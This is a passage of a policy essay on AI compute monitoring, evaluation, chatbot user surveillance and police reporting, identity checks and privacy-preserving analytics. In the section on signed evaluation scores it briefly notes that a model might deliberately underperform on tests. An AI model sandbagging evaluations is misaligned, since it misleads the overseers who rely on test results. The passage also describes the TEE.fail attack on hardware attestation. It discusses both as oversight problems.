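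The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the keys used to prove that the processor is running protected software. They could then make an Nvidia GPU appear to be operating in protected mode when it wasn't. Intel and AMD generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a hospital that trusts Microsoft to guard its data centers, but verifiers can't extend the same trust to a data center's owner, who is the party under suspicion.

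James Petrie and colleagues proposed a stronger version in 2025, with the chip and a separate security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This design would make attacks harder, but it would also make the built-in control more powerful, since the processor could enforce rules as well as record what happened. Requiring several parties to approve any new rule would make abuse harder, but it would not protect users if those parties colluded.

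#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can convince an inspector that a calculation is correct while revealing nothing else about it. The inspector doesn't have to trust the chip, so a stolen hardware key wouldn't help anyone forge a proof. However, these proofs are very slow to produce. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced proofs of training for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Checking a proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes for every training step. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one step for a model with 400 billion would take more than a year on the same equipment, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

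Proofs about running a finished model are closer to practical use. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues proved a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. In 2025, a system called ZKTorch produced proofs up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. A regulator could already ask for such a proof in a few important cases, but not for every answer a chatbot gives or for the whole training of a frontier model.

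### A genuine signature on a misleading score

All these methods are much better at verifying location and compute than capabilities. A developer could prove exactly how many operations, and even which data, went into Mythos Preview, but someone would still have to test the model to learn that it could break into web browsers.

Secure hardware could prove that a test took place and that nobody altered the score, but not that the test was a good one. If a developer gave the model too few tokens to show its full ability, the chip would correctly sign a low score. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a larger token budget and having the chip confirm it. But the regulator would still have to choose the right tasks, give the model suitable tools and notice if it was deliberately underperforming, because a chip's signature can't ensure any of these.

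## Whether monitoring would have to reach small computers

Most of the monitoring proposals so far rely on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, which few companies can afford. Critics of compute monitoring expect this to change, and they argue as follows:

1. Each year, developers need less compute to train a model with a given capability.
2. A government that wants to control that capability must therefore watch smaller and smaller machines.
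3. Small machines are everywhere, including in homes and schools.
4. A system that begins with a few data centers therefore ends as surveillance of general computing and internet traffic.

Some of the strongest supporters of controls accept much of this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

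### How fast the compute requirement falls

A common estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take

10^26 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

in five years. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second gets through about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year. The run would therefore need about 7,900 chips for a year today, but only about 33 in five years.

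Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If both trends continue, a run that costs $140 million today would cost roughly $150,000 in five years, which a small company or a criminal gang could afford.

The threefold figure is rounded from a 2024 estimate based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Recent estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, collects several equivalent to 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year, although one concerns image recognition and another the price of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might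 Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found falls of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it combined the data.

| Yearly fall | Compute for today's 10^26 run after five years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 250 for a year |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | About 33 for a year |
| 10-fold | 10^21 FLOP | One for 29 days |
| 50-fold | 3 × 10^17 FLOP | One for 13 minutes |

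The last row is hard to believe, so either the fastest rates can't continue for five years or they partly measure something else. Epoch AI says the estimates rest on few data points and doubtful statistical assumptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found that the training compute required fell by between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but it called the method quite unreliable. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. That makes a rapid fall in required training compute more plausible, but the price of using a model also depends on hardware costs and competition.

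The fall may slow as training runs get smaller. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with older and newer methods to find out where past efficiency gains came from. Earlier research had attributed a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to better algorithms. At small scales, the team could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes that help more as runs get larger: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If future gains follow this pattern, they will help a company with 100,000 chips far more than someone with 33.

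This evidence is also limited, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to reach the scale of modern training runs. They also left out most of the effect of better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the progress. One way to get better data is to train a small model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Copying an existing capability can therefore take much less compute than creating it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if a government capped large runs, researchers might put more effort into small ones.

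The critics are therefore right that the compute requirement falls, but nobody knows how much time governments have. The drop from 7,900 chips to 33 would take about eight years if the requirement halved every year, but less than two and a half if it fell tenfold every year.

### Following the frontier or banning a capability

Whether a government has to monitor smaller computers depends on what it wants to control. If it only wants early warning of what the newest models can do, it can raise the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP and rose at that rate would reach 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in five years, equivalent to about nine million of today's chips running for a year, and would still cover only a few companies.

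If the government instead wants to stop anyone from having a particular capability, such as Mythos Preview's ability to break into web browsers, it has to lower the threshold as training gets more efficient. If the threshold fell to a third of its level each year, after five years the government would be looking for clusters of 33 chips. Officials tracking the frontier would by then be looking for clusters almost 300,000 times larger.

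A frontier threshold stays narrow only if somebody keeps raising it, and nobody raised the limit for cash reports. Congress could avoid relying on officials to raise it by setting it at, say, a tenth of the largest known training run. But early warning may not be enough, because by the time small clusters can produce a capability, the government will have known about it for years and will still have no way to keep it from people who want to misuse it.

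### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop AI from getting any more capable. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. A country that broke the rules could face sanctions and, eventually, action to disrupt its AI projects.

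Sixteen chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the cap is effective against prohibited runs. It is less effective against runs that need approval, because the same chips could perform 10^22 operations in 18 days without anyone noticing.

Better algorithms would soon undermine the cap. If their efficiency tripled each year, the coalition would have to lower the cap from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, a single chip would exceed it. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI models more capable or efficient. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. According to the draft, thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to do such research.

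The treaty would thus avoid monitoring everyone's computers partly by monitoring scientists more closely. This would affect far fewer people, but it would intrude on what they study and publish. In the United States, it would also raise a First Amendment problem, since researchers share algorithms to exchange ideas, and a treaty can't override the Constitution.

Restrictions on researchers may not work for long. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that the restrictions would be much less effective if AI could do the research. METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which makes the second concern more urgent.

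Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they argue that the current path is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Narrow legal powers and shared control between countries could reduce the risk of abuse. Their argument is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is both near and preventable, since anyone who doubts either would be accepting new surveillance powers that might bring no benefit.

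On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that a ban would not have to be very invasive today, but that people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years if progress continues (*Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*). They would set the limit for individuals at about eight unmonitored H100s, even lower than the draft treaty does. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they accept that this would hamper some people's projects, because they think a limit set too high would kill everyone. In *Why a research ban?*, they concede that controls would become onerous, and fail sooner, if consumer hardware could train powerful AI. The prospect of AI development needing less computing power can therefore also support early restrictions, if a research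 ban really would stop that decline.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would ban AI capabilities directly, Fortune reported in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, according to a release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. People who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

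The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. It would ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors said in September that current models could do both. Criminal penalties would also apply to people who broke the law recklessly rather than intentionally.

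The most important word in the bill for surveillance is "possess", which appears alongside "develop", "fund" and "deploy". The ban depends on what a system can do, so a banned model would be as illegal on a home computer as in a data center. If a developer published the weights of a model that could hack, everyone who downloaded them might be breaking the law. The sponsors' summary describes monitoring frontier systems and doesn't mention searching private computers. But if the weights were public, the agency would have to ignore most of the people who had them or find a way to look for copies. It couldn't rely on matching file hashes, as companies do to find child-abuse images, because even slight further training changes a model's weights and therefore its hash.

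Congress could avoid this problem by applying the ban only to developers above a compute or revenue threshold. After METR published its findings on Anthropic, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI. The government could enforce such a bill mainly at the few companies close to building that kind of AI. Reason notes that the current bill mentions "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI building better AI, only once and doesn't define it.

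### Released weights

The argument about falling compute concerns training, but publishing a model's weights can put its capabilities on small machines immediately. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Even if every known holder agreed to delete a model, nobody could prove that no copies remained.

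Governments therefore have far more influence before a release than after it. Only a few companies can afford to train and publish a frontier model, and a rule about publication would not require monitoring the public. Such a rule would harm researchers and small businesses that depend on open models, and companies in other countries might ignore it. After publication, a government that wanted to control the model would have to watch the small clusters and personal computers that could run it. Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using such a model.

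### Training spread over many sites

Developers might also get around a limit on cluster size by linking many small clusters over the internet. Barnett suggests responses such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. He also suggests having internet providers look for data transfers typical of distributed training, though he acknowledges that competent adversaries might evade detection. This last suggestion is the clearest example of a serious AI proposal that leads to the surveillance of internet traffic that critics fear.

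Monitoring home internet traffic to detect AI training would probably work badly. Suppose a group trains a model with 10 billion parameters across several houses, and each house sends out an updated copy of the weights, about 20 gigabytes, every hour. That averages 44 megabits per second from each house, about as much as two or three high-resolution video streams. If the group encrypted the data, it would look much like an online backup to an internet provider. To find such groups, the provider would have to analyze the traffic of huge numbers of ordinary customers, and would produce many false alarms.

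Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten, argues that fears of monitoring reaching small computers are exaggerated. Alexander defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to register AI chips and inspect the data centers that hold them. The largest decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

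These figures are reassuring about the frontier, but less so about a fixed level of capability. If the compute needed to reach that level falls threefold each year, a training run at 0.1% of today's frontier scale would be enough to match today's best models in a little over six years. If it falls tenfold each year, that would take three years.

Plan A has a fallback for consumer hardware. If production of phones and computers were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments could cap it or require manufacturers to redesign chips so that they couldn't train AI. Either measure would restrict ordinary products without putting their owners under surveillance. But users might find a way around the redesign. In 2021, Nvidia began limiting how well some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, and within about 15 months users had software that removed the limit.

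Astral Codex Ten compares chip registration with the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without creating a police state. The comparison works for chip factories, of which there are few, but is less reassuring for individuals, because pharmacies also have to enter each patient's prescription in a state database. A similar rule for chips would be harmless if the buyers were all companies like Google, but would expose private individuals to surveillance if it also covered gaming computers.

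### When defenses are enough, and when they are not

A government can tolerate the spread of an old capability if defenders have made it harmless. If Mythos Preview's early users fix the flaws it found, a hobbyist who trains an equally capable model five years later won't be able to exploit those flaws on updated systems. The risk is greatest where people can't install the fixes, such as on old hospital equipment.

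Biological weapons are harder to defend against, since nobody can make people immune to a new disease in a week. Scher and colleagues argue that at least one new technology will probably be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against, and that attackers may get ahead for a time even where defenders eventually win. But a model alone can't make a pathogen. Governments can require the companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders, which means watching a few suppliers instead of everyone's computer. The argument for monitoring small computers is therefore strongest for dangers that need only software and that defenders can't counter in time.

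In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme version of this problem, in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Some people would surely use one, and ordinary policing would come too late. Civilization might then survive only if governments could watch nearly everyone and intervene immediately. Bostrom described a system in which each person wears cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behavior, and officials respond. He did not claim that such an easily made weapon exists or call for the system to be built, and he warned that building it only for emergencies would still create a risk of tyranny.

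Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the AI teaching organization fast.ai, warned against this direction in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that licensing and surveillance of AI development would probably fail to keep models away from dangerous people, because models get leaked and stolen, and that the companies and officials with full access would gain power over everyone else. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and let many people study and build models, so that more people could work on defenses.

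Howard and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because Bostrom's argument applies only if one person's misuse could destroy civilization and nothing short of near-total surveillance could prevent it. No known AI model meets that condition. If a model did and its weights were public, Howard's approach of punishing harmful uses would come too late. Howard's warning is still a good reason not to build that surveillance system in advance, since officials could abuse it long before anyone knew whether it was necessary.

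### How a wiretap law spread to the internet

A government might extend an existing monitoring system to small computers even if that isn't technically necessary. One precedent is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law that requires telephone companies to build networks police can tap. A court can fine a company that doesn't comply up to $10,000 a day.

Congress excluded "information services" from CALEA, and the House report on the bill said this exempted internet providers. But another clause allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to cover any service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. In 2004, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the commission to cover broadband. The commission agreed the next year, extending the law from telephones to the internet without another vote in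 Congress. It also included internet calling services that connect to the telephone network. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006 by two votes to one.

The officials had a real problem, since criminals were moving their conversations online. An agency monitoring compute could make a similar case for covering smaller and smaller clusters, especially if the law let it cover any machine capable of dangerous training. Still, CALEA did not lead to the monitoring of everyone's traffic, and Congress never passed the wiretap requirements for online messaging and social networks that the FBI sought from about 2010. A compute law would be harder to expand if it specified the size of the clusters it covered and required a new vote to include smaller ones.

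Equipment that lets police intercept communications can also let spies do so. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records, listened in on some people involved in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A register of small AI clusters would hold less personal data, but a system for analyzing internet traffic would be a tempting target for spies.

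In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA also required telecommunications companies to secure their networks against such intrusions. It withdrew the ruling that November under a new chairman, but the companies still had to keep their networks ready for wiretaps.

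## When AI companies monitor their users and report them

Chatbot companies store their users' conversations on their own servers, usually in a form they can read. They scan these conversations for misuse and sometimes report what they find. This is the most direct way that AI oversight can become surveillance of individuals, because the records contain both what people wrote and their account details.

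### From an automated filter to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence by ChatGPT users:

1. Automated systems look for warning signs in what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash matching.
2. Trained employees read a flagged conversation and its context, and look for patterns in the user's behavior over time.
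3. The reviewers dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a closer investigation. Users can appeal a ban.
4. Investigators assess the most serious cases against set criteria, with help from mental-health experts on difficult ones.
5. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

Human review protects users from some of the software's mistakes, such as flagging a novelist for a sentence that a killer might also type. It also means a stranger reads conversations the user may have thought were private.

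Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total includes people who broke terms unrelated to dangerous use or lived where the company doesn't offer its services, so it doesn't measure how many users were dangerous. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. Most banned users never appealed, so the overall error rate is unknown.

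American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they know about to a national clearinghouse. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 such reports, and OpenAI sent 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. For threats of violence, federal law lets companies tell the police in an emergency but doesn't require them to. On its page, OpenAI counts the government requests it receives but not the users it reports on its own initiative.

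Companies can also keep flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. Anthropic's privacy terms let it keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so a mistaken flag could stay on file for years.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a school, DW reported. The attacker then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

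O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The company's software had detected the account in June 2025, and employees had considered referring it to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral at the time. About a dozen employees debated the question, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police.

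OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. The provincial government says company representatives did not mention the account at a prearranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting, and asked for an RCMP contact a day later. Once the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed, and gave it to the police.

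O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer users who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It would have reported the account under the new criteria. The Next Web (2026) notes that these changes are voluntary and the company can reverse them at any time.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). People who were at the school filed another thirty complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI replied that much of the evidence about what caused the shooting is in British Columbia, including evidence from police, school officials and mental-health providers (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge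 shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). Police had already visited the attacker's home over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A call in June 2025 would have given them another warning, but no one can know whether they would have prevented the attack.

Outsiders have also struggled to examine OpenAI's handling of the case. The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

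### The duties that Canada sought

After the shooting, some people suggested extending the Online Harms Act, a lapsed bill on social media, to chatbots. Geist (2026) objected in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that the bill exempted private messages and, with a narrow exception, did not require companies to search for harmful content. Only the user and the company normally see a chatbot prompt, so he considers it closer to a private message or a web search than to a public post.

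On June 10, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), which was at second reading in the House of Commons in late August. Cheng reported that the minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when he announced it. As drafted, the bill would require a new regulator to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's in June 2025, because the danger would not have to be imminent. Chatbots would also have to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to commit suicide.

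The bill again says companies need not proactively search for harmful content. But its exemption for private messages covers social media and certain other online services, not chatbots. An opinion article in The Epoch Times argues that unclear duties combined with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor and report more. The guidelines would not create a binding duty to report, which weakens the argument somewhat. Companies might still treat them as binding, because after an attack a court would ask why they had ignored them.

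The British Columbia government (2026) wants more than guidelines and has called for "clear, enforceable expectations" about reporting credible threats. In September, the province's attorney general asked Canada's federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

### Whether companies should have to report threats

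Without a law, each company decides for itself when to call the police, and it can change its policy when public attention fades. The police can combine a worrying chat with facts the company doesn't have, such as earlier visits to a home or guns registered there. A law could also protect users by limiting what companies hand over and requiring them to keep records of each referral.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning to kill someone. A filter catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, or about 50,000 people. If human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the innocent users and refer 80 of the planners, the police receive 580 names, 500 of them innocent users. Now suppose a lower legal threshold for reporting makes the reviewers less willing to dismiss people, so that they dismiss only 90% of the innocent users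 and refer 85 planners. The police would then receive 5,085 names, with five more planners and 4,500 more innocent users than before. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, says in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

False alarms can do harm. Armed officers may make a mental-health crisis worse. Futurism suggested that someone could impersonate an enemy, type threats into ChatGPT and get the enemy's home raided. OpenAI has cited the distress of an unexpected police visit as a reason not to enforce its rules too aggressively.

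A reporting duty could also discourage people from seeking help. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had said that summer that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. People troubled by violent thoughts may have no intention of acting on them, but would have good reason to keep quiet if an AI company might report them to the police. There is some evidence that surveillance changes what people read. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013, visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20%, according to a study by the legal scholar Jon Penney.

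A narrow duty seems defensible, under which a company must report a specific, serious threat once its staff conclude that one exists, but need not search for threats. In the United States, a duty to search would also raise the Fourth Amendment problems discussed earlier. However, a narrow duty might not have led to a report about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's reviewers had concluded that the threat was not imminent. A threshold low enough to catch that case would have led companies to give police the names of many more innocent people.

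### When chat logs serve other purposes

Once a company stores conversations, people with no interest in AI safety can ask for them. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall. The order covered chats that users deleted, but exempted some business customers.

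One user complained to the court that this amounted to a nationwide mass surveillance program. Wang rejected the comparison because a private company was holding the data only for a lawsuit. She was right that nobody was using the logs to watch particular people, but millions of users outside the lawsuit could no longer erase what they had written. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. Wang later ordered the company to give the news organizations a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names helps, but a detailed account of someone's illness or divorce may still identify them.

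Police requests for user data are growing quickly. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires American agencies to have a warrant or its equivalent to get conversations, but only a subpoena to get other account information. OpenAI can disclose either without legal process in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. It normally notifies the user before handing over data, unless the law forbids notice.

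| Requests to OpenAI | Account information | Conversations and other content | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for that period, the second from the OpenAI report a year later, and the third from the transparency page. Requests for content rose about elevenfold in 18 months, although they remain very rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 of 75 requests for content, but disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists two content requests in the same period, covering eight accounts.

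Investigators usually identify a suspect and then get a warrant for that person's chats. In 2025, Homeland Security investigators instead got a warrant to find out from OpenAI who had entered certain ChatGPT prompts, which a suspected administrator of child-abuse websites had told an undercover agent he had used. This kind of warrant exposes few people if the prompt is unusual, but one covering everyone who had asked how to get an abortion would expose a great many.

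Lawyers in civil cases can also request chats, and OpenAI (2026) has published instructions for serving these requests. Companies could reduce all these risks by deleting conversations sooner, but it would then be harder for them to recognize banned users who return, and investigators might find the conversations already gone after an attack.

### Identity checks for powerful models

In December 2026, Microsoft proposed extending know-your-customer (KYC) checks from cloud computing to the use of AI models. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for "risk-based" checks on anyone who obtains frontier-scale compute or "elevated access to high-risk capabilities". Providers would identify the customer and whoever ultimately controls the access, then look for signs of a hijacked account, evasion or serious misuse. Microsoft also wants countries to agree on minimum standards for monitoring, record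 keeping and information sharing.

In the best case, anonymous use would remain possible for ordinary purposes. Someone could ask a chatbot about a rash without identification, but a security company that wanted a model to write working attacks would have to prove who it was. The company may prefer this to a model that refuses to help with attacks at all. OpenAI already requires some developers to verify their identity with a government document before using certain advanced models.

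How much identity checks affect anonymous use depends on what counts as high-risk. People want the most capable public models for everyday work, and a provider worried about penalties could find it easier to check everyone than to separate out the risky uses. A journalist investigating a spyware company or a dissident studying how to evade censorship might need the same capabilities that trigger a check, and could be in danger if the records leaked. Criminals could avoid the checks by using stolen identities or downloading an open model that no provider controls. Checks therefore make the most sense for models with their safeguards removed, which few people need.

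Bill C-34 would require companies whose services give access to pornographic content to verify or estimate users' ages and then destroy the personal information they collected. A KYC system, by contrast, has to keep its records, because investigators use them later to find out who was behind an account.

### Anthropic's limits on surveillance of Americans

A government that oversees AI companies may also want to use their models for surveillance. Anthropic had been supplying Claude to the Pentagon, but its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that it was illegal, but they refused to let a supplier set limits on military use.

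The two sides disagreed mostly about whether "lawful" was enough protection. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. The number of analysts once limited this practice, so AI could turn it into mass surveillance without any change in the law.

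When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for companies that a foreign adversary might exploit. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

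The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected governments, not contractors, should decide how to defend a country, and that commanders can't depend on a tool its maker might restrict during an operation. But it could have addressed that concern by buying from another company. Punishing Anthropic gave other developers a reason not to ask for similar limits.

The National Security Agency, which decides which models qualify for the government's voluntary review, is part of the Defense Department. So the department that helps examine unreleased models also wants to use them and has penalized a company that tried to restrict their use. There is no public evidence that officials have used a review to press a company to drop its limits on surveillance, but the review framework is secret, so outsiders would struggle to find out.

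### What governments can learn without users' conversations

Because testing a model requires no user data, governments need such data mainly to find out what people are doing with the model.

| Question | Evidence | Users' data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model break into a protected network? | A test with the safeguards switched off | None |
| Can people get around its safeguards? | Attempts by expert testers | None, though real attempts may reveal tricks the testers missed |
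| Is a type of misuse becoming more common? | Totals from many conversations | Yes, but officials need only see the totals |
| Who is running a scam or planning an attack? | Particular conversations and account details | Yes, from identifiable people |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gives an example of the last kind. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, which no test of the model could have revealed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company used a lead from WhatsApp to find a Cambodian scam network, then shared information with other companies and the authorities. Investigations like these can start from a specific lead, but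 they still require someone to examine what users wrote.

Companies can study trends by analyzing conversations in bulk. In Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, Claude summarizes each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. The system discards groups with too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might therefore see that many people were asking for help with job applications without seeing any individual chat. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

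Clio has also helped Anthropic find networks of accounts producing spam. In these investigations, authorized staff can trace a group back to the accounts behind it, so users' privacy depends partly on the company's internal rules. A government that received only the totals would also have to trust the company's choice of categories, unless an auditor could check a sample of the conversations.

Differential privacy offers a more formal guarantee. The company adds random noise to each total so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data is in it. If each person can change a count by at most one, a common method adds noise with a typical size of

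√2 ÷ ε,

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, the noise is typically about 14. That makes no practical difference to a count of a million people who asked for help with programming. But if three people had asked for help making a pathogen, the published figure might be 17 or even below zero, and officials couldn't tell whether there had been any such requests at all.
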